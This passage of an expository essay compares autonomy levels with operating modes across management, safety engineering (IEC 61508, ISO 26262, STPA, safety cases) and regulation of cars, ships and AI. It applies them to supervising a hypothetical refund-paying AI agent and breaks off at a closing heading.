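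These studies are weaker evidence about what causes reliability. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't see whether others switched in the same way and still had accidents. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a false alarm in the US nuclear forces, which also had strict training and many backups. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Rehearsed emergency modes make people respond quickly, which is dangerous when the signal is wrong.

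### Task-relevant maturity

In *High Output Management* (1983), Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, combines the ladder with the modes. He argues that how closely a manager supervises someone should depend on that person's "task-relevant maturity", meaning their experience, training and readiness to take responsibility for a particular task. When this maturity is low, the manager specifies what to do, when and how. When it is higher, the two discuss the work and the manager offers support. When it is high, the manager agrees on goals with the person and mostly monitors.

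Each task has its own ladder of maturity levels. Grove describes a very successful sales manager whom Intel put in charge of part of a factory. The new job was about as big as the old one, but the manager struggled because he had never done that kind of work. Intel couldn't give him the same independence in manufacturing that he'd had in sales. Similarly, James Phoenix couldn't give his coding agent as much independence on a client's code as on his own.

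Grove also expects maturity to fall when the work changes. He compares this to someone who has driven on country roads for years and suddenly has to drive on a crowded city freeway. Under Grove's rule, the refund shop would supervise disputes more closely when fraud rises in December and keep supervising delivery fees as before.

Grove based this rule on his experience as a manager, not on an experiment. It resembles an older theory, situational leadership, which Vecchio (1987) tested on 303 high-school teachers. The theory seemed to work mainly for newly hired teachers, who benefited from more structure. The evidence for loosening supervision later was much weaker. The best-supported part of Grove's rule may therefore be the advice to start with close supervision.

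Grove's rule also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. More experience wouldn't make a mistake by ExxonMobil's oilfield adviser any easier to undo. To choose a mode, the refund shop would need to consider both Grove's rule and the seriousness of a mistake.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

Much of the research on Nolan's stages, the CMM and DORA's capabilities should carry over to companies that adopt AI agents, because it is about organisations and these companies still have budgets, departments and managers who value certification. Research on supervising people carries over less well to supervising agents.

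An employee who has handled 3,000 refunds is the same person the next day, with more experience, but an agent may learn nothing from the same work unless the shop stores the lessons and feeds them back. Grove's rule still works if "experience" means the agent's track record, but that record starts over with each new model.

Employees also make mistakes more independently than copies of one agent do. Suppose each of ten clerks has a 2% chance of misreading a confusing new refund policy. If they read it separately, the chance that all ten get it wrong is 0.02¹⁰, which is practically zero, and a colleague will probably notice the odd decision. Ten copies of one agent with the same policy and instructions may all make the same mistake, so the chance that all ten get it wrong could be close to 2%. Adding more copies doesn't provide the second opinion that air traffic controllers get from a colleague.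 A different model might help, as long as it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

Monitoring has to change when work is done faster. If a clerk handles 50 refunds a day, a manager who reviews them every Friday has 250 to check, but an agent that handles 5,000 a day will have processed 25,000 by then. The shop should schedule reviews by the number of actions or the money at risk, and have software stop the agent between reviews.

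An employee may also be careful because they could lose a bonus, a job or a professional licence. The shop can switch an agent off, but there is little evidence that this deters it the way dismissal deters people. Responsibility stays with the shop and its managers. They need to keep enough real authority to carry out that responsibility, because a clerk who signs off 5,000 refunds a day has only formal authority over them.

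Agents are in some ways easier to supervise than people. The shop can give an agent the same difficult case 100 times, or change a single instruction and compare the results, which it can't do with a new employee. For simple, well-recorded tasks, tests on old requests could replace some of the probation that a person needs. Where the old records don't show which decision was right, the shop would still have to start with close supervision.

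## Autonomy levels in safety engineering and development plans

Organisations also use autonomy levels to plan what to build. The US armed forces had been doing this for drones and other unmanned vehicles. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, urged them to stop in a report that includes the heading "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful".

The board favoured autonomy. It found that the military underused proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing. It suspected that autonomy levels were part of the reason, because they reinforced commanders' fears of machines acting without limits.

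### Why the board rejected levels

Military planners had turned Sheridan's levels, which describe who is doing what at a given moment, into development roadmaps. The board objects to three ideas that people read into the levels: that autonomy means handing over a complete task, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that each level is harder to build than the one below. SAE's airport shuttle is a counterexample to the last idea, since it operates at Level 4 with simpler technology than a Level 3 car.

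A mission also contains many functions. People and computers can divide each one differently, as in Miller's reconnaissance flight, and the division can change during the mission. A drone with six functions and ten levels for each has a million possible profiles, and a roadmap with ten milestones can describe only ten of them.

The board's most serious criticism is that these roadmaps produced brittle designs, which fail outside expected conditions. When a milestone is a computer function, developers have a reason to build it even if it doesn't help the people using the vehicle. They may neglect the displays that let operators confirm the vehicle is following the mission's priorities. The military then has to add staff to fill the gaps. The board reports that it was not unusual for 170 people to support one drone patrol. The extra data from Predator drones required 30% more analysts, yet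 only 5% of what the drones collected reached soldiers on the ground.

These figures show that an unmanned aircraft can need many people, but they are weak evidence against autonomy levels. The board didn't compare programmes that used level-based roadmaps with programmes that didn't. It also reports that the military rushed these systems into war with too little time for training and planning, which could explain much of the extra staff.

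### The replacement and the return of levels

The board proposed asking three questions about each design: who could use the help, from the pilot of one vehicle to the commander of a whole mission; when in the mission it would help; and what the new function might make worse. For the third question, the board lists five trade-offs. The last column applies them to the refund shop.

| Trade-off | What can go wrong | Example in the refund shop |
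|---|---|---|
| Best results or resilience | The system fails in new situations | The agent mishandles a new kind of complaint |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | It sticks to a plan that no longer fits | It refunds a customer who now wants a replacement |
| Central or distributed control | Coordination takes too much work | Clerks spend their day directing helper agents |
| Local or global view | People get too much data | Nobody can read all the logs |
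| Short-term or long-term goals | People and machines stop working well together | The queue is short, but clerks forget how to judge claims |

This is a good list of questions for a designer, but it lacks the milestones a programme manager needs to plan the next year's work. The board called the framework a candidate for others to refine. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, a presentation by the task force's leaders, Murphy and Shields (2012), repeated the advice to abandon levels. The report also prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, in which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues examine misconceptions about autonomy. David Woods, a co-author, had served on the task force, so the article isn't fully independent support for the task force's conclusions.

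The framework doesn't seem to have taken hold. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) instead sorted the technology under four headings: sense, think/decide, act, and team. It still kept the idea that autonomy comes from delegating a decision within set boundaries.

Levels had returned by then. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley introduced as the service's chief scientist, uses her scheme, in which each function has its own adjustable level of autonomy. On an F-16 fighter, for example, a pilot flies the aircraft, but the system that prevents collisions with the ground is fully autonomous. It takes control at the last possible moment, pulls the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot.

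Setting levels for each function answers the board's objection that a mission contains many functions. It also makes the levels much like operating modes, because the pilot usually chooses them according to the risk, the need, and how easily the pilot can check the system's work. The U.S. Air Force advises designers to automate at the lowest level necessary, which is hard to reconcile with a ladder of maturity levels. But it still uses the ladder as a forecast, because it expects many of its systems to evolve towards higher levels over several decades.

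Kaber recommends a more limited use of levels. Designers would use them at the concept stage to identify feasible ways of dividing the work, then add other methods for detailed design and testing. The refund shop could sketch a drafting agent and a paying agent this way before spending money on either, but the sketch wouldn't show that the shop should build the drafting agent first.

### Driving as a test of the forecast

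The car industry has not developed in the order of the driving levels. By late 2026, supervised systems at Level 2 and driverless cars at Level 4 were growing, while two of the best-known Level 3 systems, which let drivers look away until the car signals them to take over, were disappearing.

BMW dropped its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, its flagship, and Mercedes dropped its own from the updated S-Class. TechRider.ro's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă* compares BMW's old system with its replacement:

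| | Personal Pilot (Level 3) | Motorway Assistant (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €6,000 | €1,450, with city functions |
| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| What the driver may do | Read emails, but stay ready to take over | Take their hands off the wheel, but watch the road |

Buyers therefore paid four times as much for a system that worked at less than half the speed. A driver who spends 20 minutes a week in slow motorway traffic could use the Level 3 system for about 87 hours in five years, at a cost of €69 per hour. Mercedes's American version had similar limits. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that it cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware and worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph.

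Level 3 is also expensive for the manufacturer. Fleetpoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* puts the development cost at up to $1.5 billion, about twice that of Level 2. According to market analysts at S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver stays responsible at Level 2. A carmaker that moves from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore takes on much more risk and can sell the system in fewer places.

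Supervised systems avoid most of these problems. In *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year*, Chilton (2026) reports that BMW will extend its Level 2 system to city and country roads in Germany from 2027. But the commercial success of supervised systems doesn't show that they are safe. Canellas and Haga criticise Level 2 as "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the driver. The rest is mostly monitoring, which people do badly for long periods. Carmakers may therefore be choosing Level 2 partly because it makes the driver responsible for a job that is hard to do well.

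Level 4 has grown as a taxi service. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. A taxi company has more to gain from Level 4 than a car owner has from Level 3, because it no longer needs a driver in each car. It can also choose where its cars go. However, Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to state data in Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

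Waymo's safety record is good so far. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figures for 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026: 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is with ordinary driving, so it doesn't show that a Level 4 car is safer than a Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

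### Whether driving refutes the ladder

Not every company has to go through every level. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years before Mercedes's Level 3 system reached American buyers.

Level 3 may still have a future. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that BMW is still developing its system. A Mercedes spokesperson said to expect a more useful system within two or three years, and S&P Global thinks cheaper sensors and better software will help. Some of the trouble was bad luck, since Mercedes lost the supplier of a key sensor. A defender of ladders can reasonably say that Level 3 arrived too early, but a forecast that allows companies to skip a level, abandon it and return to it later isn't much use for planning.

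Waymo does introduce its driverless service in stages. When it enters a new city, its cars first drive with trained specialists behind the wheel, and the driverless service comes later. Each stage produces evidence for the next, as defenders of gradual promotion recommend. But the stages reflect where the cars have been shown to perform well, and none of them is Level 3.

Waymo can also move back down. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (Сега, 2026) reports that California's regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Three cars had driven into a construction zone, and a day later another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in every market but continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. By SAE's definitions, the cars were at Level 4 before and after the change.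 In Koopman's terms, they were now in Autonomous mode on city streets and Road testing mode on freeways, which is much more useful for a passenger or a road crew to know than the SAE level.

### What safety standards grade

Paul Scharre's *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, written for War on the Rocks after the board's report, compares a landmine with a toaster to show that autonomy has three independent dimensions: the human's control over the machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of decision it makes. Both devices work without human involvement once someone has set them, and they are alike on the first two dimensions. They differ in the consequences of their actions, and safety engineers base their grades on those consequences.

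IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions, which are specific protective jobs such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Each function's grade, called its safety integrity level (SIL), depends on how much engineers calculate it has to reduce the risk. The standard has one set of bands for functions needed no more than once a year and another for functions needed more often or continuously.

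| Level | Rarely needed: probability of failing when needed | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Unlike autonomy levels, SIL bands divide up a measurable quantity, the failure rate, which has a true zero. Each band is ten times stricter than the one before. The bands also aren't stages of maturity, since a plant that needs SIL 1 for a valve gains little by paying for SIL 4.

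The standard covers harm to people and the environment, but its arithmetic also works for the refund shop's daily spending cap. Suppose the agent starts overpaying badly once a year, and the shop can accept the cap failing to stop this once in 200 years. The cap may then fail in 1 of 200 such events, or 0.5%, which is in the SIL 2 band. If a clerk stops nine out of ten of these events before they reach the cap, the cap is needed only once in ten years. It may then fail 5% of the time, so SIL 1 is enough. Removing the clerk raises the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

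The clerk helps only by catching the problem. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If clerks caught these events at the same rate, the cap could fail at most about 0.58% of the time. It would need SIL 2 with or without the clerk.

A clean record can't establish that a system meets the higher bands. By the 3/n rule, showing fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour takes about 300 million hours of operation without such a failure, which is 34,000 years for one machine or 34 years for a fleet of a thousand. For this reason, IEC 61508 also recommends design methods, reviews and tests for each level, with stricter ones for higher levels. If agents move up an autonomy ladder on their record alone, there is no comparable safeguard against rare, serious failures.

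### What changes when nobody can take over

The car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, ISO 26262, takes the human into account directly. For each hazard, engineers make three ratings:

| Rating | What it measures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | How badly people could be hurt | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure (E) | How often the car is in a situation where the fault is dangerous | E1: very rarely | E4: over 10% of operating time |
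| Controllability (C) | Whether the driver or others could avoid the harm | C1: at least 99% could | C3: fewer than 90% could |

The ratings determine the required integrity level, from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard lists the levels in a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

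If a car that steers itself on the motorway suddenly stops steering in a bend, the crash could kill someone (S3), and the car spends much of its time on such roads (E4). Perhaps 95% of drivers who are watching the road would correct the steering in time (C2). If the driver is asleep or there is no driver, almost nobody could (C3). The third row covers a driverless shuttle that moves at walking pace around a closed site, where a steering fault would cause light injuries at worst.

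| Vehicle | Driving level | S + E + C | Required integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway car with an attentive driver | 2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| Motorway car with no driver | 4 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |
| Slow shuttle with no driver | 4 | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | B |

The first two rows support the people who design ladders. When the road and the fault stay the same, removing the human makes the steering system's job more demanding, so Reavis is right to require stronger controls as autonomy rises. That rule does not hold for the shuttle in the third row, which has a higher autonomy level than the supervised car but needs less steering integrity because a failure does less harm. Safety engineers therefore accept graded levels, but they grade the risk of a particular function in a particular setting.

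The ratings also help explain why Level 3 is expensive. ISO 26262 lets engineers meet a D requirement with two sufficiently independent parts that each meet B, such as two separate steering controllers. At Level 2, an attentive driver provides some of that backup. A Level 3 driver who is reading can't correct the steering within a second, so the manufacturer has to build the backup into the car.

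The controllability rating is the weak point because engineers normally assume a trained driver who is fit to drive and obeys the law, while a real Level 2 driver may have stopped watching the road. If only 80% of real drivers would catch the fault, the supervised car is rated C3 and also needs ASIL D. A company that assumes drivers are attentive can therefore build the car to a lower safety standard than its real drivers need.

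ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. A car can crash with every part working as designed, because its software misinterprets sensor data. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers those cases. The incident with Waymo's cars in the construction zone may have been such a case. This is probably the more common problem for AI agents. For example, a refund agent that accepts a false story hasn't malfunctioned.

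### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Before engineers can grade a hazard, they have to find it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed with colleagues at MIT, treats people and software alike as controllers that act on what they believe about the system. For each action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. Applied to paying a refund, they might turn up the following:

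- **Nobody acts:** the clerk thinks the agent pays small refunds by itself, and the agent is waiting for approval.
- **Someone acts when they shouldn't:** the agent pays a claim on an account that is under suspicion.
- **The timing is wrong:** the payment leaves before the fraud check has finished.
- **The action continues too long or stops too soon:** helper agents keep paying after a manager has switched the refund agent to drafting only.

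The analyst then asks which beliefs could have led each controller to make the mistake. The analyst therefore identifies mode confusion as a cause of hazards during the design stage, before any accident. Knowing the autonomy level helps little with this, because the first and last examples depend on how people and agents communicate.

A safety case brings the analysis together in a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, sets out what such a case should cover for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. For unattended refunds under $60, the shop might claim that it can't lose more than $5,000 in a day. The evidence would include tests of the cap, proof that the agent can't alter it, and a record of who can change it.

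The claim applies only under its stated conditions, so the shop has to revise the safety case when those change. A case for driverless taxis on city streets doesn't cover freeways, even though the car is at Level 4 on both. If the shop switched to a new model, the evidence about the agent's judgement would no longer apply, but the tests of the cap would still be valid as long as the cap doesn't depend on the model. This is an advantage over a promotion record, which the shop would have to restart.

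A safety case can also miss a serious danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case should have identified the danger, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found the case full of errors and concluded that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A shop could make the same mistake with an agent that has paid refunds for two years without trouble, if whoever writes the safety case treats that record as proof that the agent is safe and doesn't look for ways it could still fail.

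## Levels and modes in law and certification

A shop can write its own safety case and expect its staff to follow it, but a regulator has to write rules for companies that may prefer to avoid them. Suppose a government required a licence for every refund agent at "level 3 or above", where level 2 means a clerk approves each batch of refunds. The shop would have to work out whether its agent needs a licence. Customers who lost money would need to know whether to blame the shop, the vendor or the clerk. The shop might also avoid the licence by having a clerk click "approve all" every morning without reading the refunds.

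A legal classification needs a clear threshold, a responsible party and a test that is hard to game. Recent rules for cars, ships and AI differ widely in how much they rely on numbered levels.

### China's duties for each driving level

In August 2026 China's industry ministry released two mandatory standards, one for Level 2 cars and one for Levels 3 and 4. The first takes effect in January 2027 and the second in July, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. SAE International says its levels are not a safety standard, so a regulator that uses levels has to add the safety requirements.

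China's requirements vary with what the driver must do at each level. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road, so the steering wheel must detect human skin and sensors in the cabin must monitor the driver. Some older systems only checked for small pulls on the wheel, and drivers got around them by hanging a weight on one side. At Level 3 the driver may have to take over, so the car must monitor whether they are ready, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports.

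The standards are also a response to labels such as "L2.9", which carmakers used to suggest that a car was almost at Level 3. Like the "Level 2-Plus" that SAE's Barbara Wendling rejects, such a label leaves the driver's duties unchanged. In October 2025 a car in assisted driving mode hit a broken-down truck on a Chinese expressway and killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 360 metres. Investigators blamed distraction and over-reliance on the system. The crash shows what can happen when a driver expects too much of Level 2, though it doesn't show that a label was the cause.

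The standards' effect on who pays after a crash is less clear. City News Service reports that carmakers, which often used to blame the driver, will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. China Daily's summary of the ministry's announcement covers testing, driver monitoring and misuse but doesn't mention liability.

### The British test of who is in charge

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses no numbered levels. A car passes the Act's self-driving test if its designers intended a feature to drive without a human controlling the car or watching the road in order to step in, and if the government is satisfied that the feature can do so safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. SAE's levels depend only on the designers' intention.

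The government then assigns each feature one of two modes of operation:

| | User in charge | No user in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the driving | The company named in the authorisation | The company named in the authorisation |
| Who deals with problems on the trip | The user, if the car asks them to take over | A licensed operator |
| Who has to be in the car | Someone awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat | Nobody |
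| Who handles insurance and similar duties | The user | The operator |

The boundary between these modes differs from the one between Levels 3 and 4. The explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describe a system that drives only the motorway part of a journey. Even if it can bring the car to a safe stop without help, which would put it at Level 4, someone has to drive the rest of the way. That person, the user in charge, is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself but still has to secure the load, check the children's seatbelts and stay off their phone.

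Several provisions deal with mode confusion. If a car has more than one self-driving feature, it must always be possible to tell which one is on. A car that prompts its user to take over must give them enough time, keep driving safely while it waits, alert them again when the time runs out, and handle the situation if they don't respond. If the government withdraws or changes an authorisation, the rules should reduce the chance that people keep using the feature without knowing about the change.

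The UK has yet to set out the details of how a car hands control back to a person. The government's *Automated Vehicles*, a consultation on the principles for judging whether a car is safe enough, leaves those details to other rules. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS says it expects the full regulatory system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

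A carmaker can still avoid responsibility for the driving by designing its system to need a watchful driver. The UK Act makes this less attractive by restricting what the company may tell its customers. Unless the government has authorised the car as self-driving, it will be an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to promote it in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The law assumes that an unauthorised car can't drive itself safely and legally, so a carmaker can't defend its advertising by arguing that the car is nearly good enough.

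### The global regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulation for automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires manufacturers to show that a system can safely perform the entire driving task. In SAE's terms, the regulation therefore starts to apply between Levels 2 and 3. It also covers vehicles that can operate with no human available to take over, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains, so Levels 3 and 4 come under the same rules.

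The manufacturer has the main responsibility under the rules described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It must have an audited system for managing safety, test the vehicles on tracks, on roads and in simulation, and monitor them once they are on sale. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The vehicle must also record safety data, which makes responsibility easier to assign. If a car switches between human and automated driving several times on one trip, investigators need to know which mode was active when it crashed.

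China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that China, the European Union, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly led the work on the code. China attaches duties to levels domestically, while the UK doesn't. They could agree on one regulation because both treat a car differently once nobody has to watch the road.

### From degrees to modes at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed how its existing rules would apply to autonomous ships. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, describes them roughly as follows:

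| Degree | Who controls the ship | Crew on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew, with automated support | Yes |
| 2 | Operators elsewhere | Yes |
| 3 | Operators elsewhere | No |
| 4 | The ship's own systems | Not specified |

The degrees combine how much the ship does by itself with where the people are. Moving from Degree 2 to Degree 3 removes the crew but doesn't require the ship to do more by itself. A Degree 3 ship that someone steers from an office the whole way could be less autonomous than a Degree 1 ship with a good autopilot.

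The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, uses modes of operation in its definitions, in its rules on operation and on the form that accompanies a ship's certificate. Morgan reports that the code covers all four degrees, but they appear in none of these places. The code defines an autonomous ship only as one that can operate without people "to a varying degree". The IMO's safety committee had already agreed on "Modes of Operation" as a working term in June 2023, according to IACS (2026), the association of ship classification societies.

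Under the new code, a mode specifies which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, who or what performs them, who supervises, and where everyone is. The mode can change during a voyage, and the ship's operating plan has to give the criteria and procedure for each change. A simplified entry on the certificate form might look like this:

| Part of the voyage | Function | Who performs it | Who supervises |
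|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Navigation | Software on the ship | Remote operator ashore |
| Open sea | Engine control | Software on the ship | Engineer on board |
| Port approach | Navigation | Remote operator ashore | Master |
| Port approach | Mooring | Crew | Master |

No single degree of autonomy describes this ship well. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, argues that one label makes autonomy look more fixed and hierarchical than it is. A port also needs to know who has authority during the approach and what happens if the link to shore fails.

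The code makes responsibility clear by requiring every ship to have a human master in every mode. The master may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. The code is less clear about which ships it covers. It applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions when the government that registers the ship considers the ordinary rules impracticable or insufficient, so two governments could treat identical ships differently. Georgios Kasimatis of the classification society DNV explains in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that approvals are still made case by case.

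Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, objects that the code defines autonomous functions as working without human intervention and then requires human oversight of them. The two provisions are compatible if software can run a function while someone stands by, as a car can drive itself with a user in charge. But the oversight rule requires the people responsible to be able and prepared at all times to take over without putting the outcome at risk. Experiments on supervision give little reason to expect that someone would meet this requirement after watching a ship sail itself for six hours.

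The code took effect in July 2026, and for now governments can choose whether to apply it. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes plans for a mandatory version that would enter into force in January 2032. There is no record yet showing whether ships run under modes have fewer accidents.

### General rules for AI

The EU AI Act (2024) defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Its introductory text says this means some independence from human involvement, but the Act doesn't list the levels or say how to tell them apart. The phrase helps determine what counts as AI, while most of the Act's duties depend on the system's intended use.

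A bank's AI that scores people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk even if a human makes every lending decision, while the shop's refund agent probably isn't, even if it issues refunds without human approval. This makes sense if the aim is to protect people from serious harm, since a wrong credit score can leave someone without a home. How the work is divided can still matter, because an AI in a listed high-risk area may not count as high-risk if it only does narrow or preparatory work and doesn't profile people.

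Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Nobody has to convert autonomy into a number, but a company also can't look up how much oversight its system needs. Two companies with the same system might in good faith reach different conclusions about how closely to watch it.

The EU AI Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule specifies a division of work, as an operating mode does. An inspector can check whether two people signed more easily than whether the second person examined the match.

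Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to assess the risks before deploying an agent and to limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also advises them to choose checkpoints where a human must approve an action, such as one that is hard to reverse. In the framework, an agent's autonomy is one of several risk factors, along with whether it can change data or only read it.

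For the refund shop, this would mean choosing checkpoints by refund amount and how easily it could recover the money, much as it chose its modes. The framework also warns against trusting automation too readily. Because it is guidance, it can leave the exact thresholds to each company, but a law with fines would have to be more precise.

### Certificates that cap an agent's autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would set the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (such as its model, instructions and tools) and the environment it works in. An outside body would issue each certificate after reviewing the developer's evidence.

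This proposal uses levels but avoids some of their usual problems. An agent could be certified for the approver level in one shop and only the collaborator level in another, and this wouldn't imply that the second shop is less mature. Each certificate sets only a maximum level, so either shop could supervise its agent more closely.

The level alone would still be too little information. Two agents could both be at the approver level even if one needs approval for refunds above $50 and the other only for refunds above $5,000. The certificate would have to include the limit as part of the specification or the environment. Once it also covers the tools, the monitoring and the fallback, it describes an operating mode, and the level number is mostly a heading for that description.

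A certificate also doesn't settle who pays when a certified agent makes a mistake. The developer might point to the certificate, and the shop might say it relied on that certificate.

### Liability classes modelled on the UK Act

In *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, Soder and colleagues (2025) address liability by sorting AI agents into classes drawn from the UK Act. They propose that responsibility should move from the user towards the company behind the agent as the user loses control over the agent's actions.

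If the same scheme covered refunds, a clerk who checks and issues each payment would be like an ordinary driver, and the clerk, or more likely their employer, would answer for the payment. A clerk who only has to respond when the agent asks for help would be like a user in charge. If the agent works with no clerk available, the vendor would answer for the agent's decisions, and the shop would have duties like those of a licensed operator.

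This gives vendors a good incentive, because a company that wants to sell an agent as needing no supervision has to accept responsibility for it. It also gives them a reason to claim that every agent needs supervision. A vendor could require by contract that a clerk review each refund, even if the agent issues 5,000 a day. One clerk would then have only formal authority, with less than six seconds for each refund in an eight-hour day.

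The UK Act gives users in charge some protection from this by requiring the car to allow them enough time to take over. A similar rule for agents could hold a supervisor responsible for an agent's mistake only if they had the time, information and authority to stop it. Courts could estimate the time from the agent's logs, but would find it harder to judge whether the supervisor had enough information.

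Cars also have a simpler chain of responsibility than AI agents. The UK government names one company as responsible for each authorised vehicle. A refund agent may use one company's model and another's software, with a payment limit that the shop chose. If the shop raises the limit to $5,000 by mistake, the agent's high autonomy would be an odd reason to blame the model's developer. The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider of a system and the organisation that uses it. That organisation can take on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system.

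An autonomy class is a reasonable starting point for dividing liability between a vendor and a user, but a court would also need to know who controlled the setting that caused the loss.

### What lapses when something changes

A classification describes a system at one time, and AI agents change often. The rules and proposals differ in which changes matter and what has to happen next:

| Scheme | What triggers a new look | What happens |
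|---|---|---|
| China's standards | A software update that affects automated driving | Safety validation, including road tests, before release |
| UK Act | The car breaks a traffic law, misses a requirement, or no longer passes the test everywhere it may drive itself | The government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| IMO code | New hardware, software, operations or management | A review of the operating plan, a repeat of the affected part of the risk assessment if the plan changes, and a new survey after major changes |
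| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance, or a new intended purpose | A new assessment |
| Feng and colleagues' certificates | A different specification or environment | The old certificate no longer describes the agent |

A rule that applies only to software updates would miss some important changes. If the shop raises the refund limit from $60 to $600, the software stays the same but each mistake can cost ten times as much. The IMO's broader trigger would cover this kind of change. In its example, a control centre approved to run one ship remotely takes on a second, and the government may have to review the approval although neither ship has changed. The refund shop would be making a similar change if it asked one clerk to supervise two agents.

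The British triggers depend mostly on results, so they can also catch changes that nobody made deliberately. If a car can't handle a new kind of road layout, the government can suspend its authorisation even though its software hasn't changed. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a new fraud that it can't recognise. But something may have to go wrong before anyone notices the change.

Requiring a new certificate after every change would be unworkable for many agents. A vendor that updates the model four times a year, changes a tool every month and edits the instructions every week would make 68 changes a year, or about one every five days. If each review took two weeks, the agent would almost never have a valid certificate.

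The EU AI Act deals with this by exempting changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance. A certificate could also lapse only in part, much as a new model undermines only some of the evidence in a safety case. It would still cover a payment limit that the model can't alter, but it wouldn't cover the agent's accuracy until the vendor had tested the new model.

Suspending a certificate should also have a defined result. An agent could be restricted to drafting if clerks are available, but a ship in mid-ocean can't simply stop being autonomous. The IMO code requires ships to have fallback states for when they leave their operating limits, and an authority that withdraws a permission needs a similar fallback.

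### Whether law needs levels or roles

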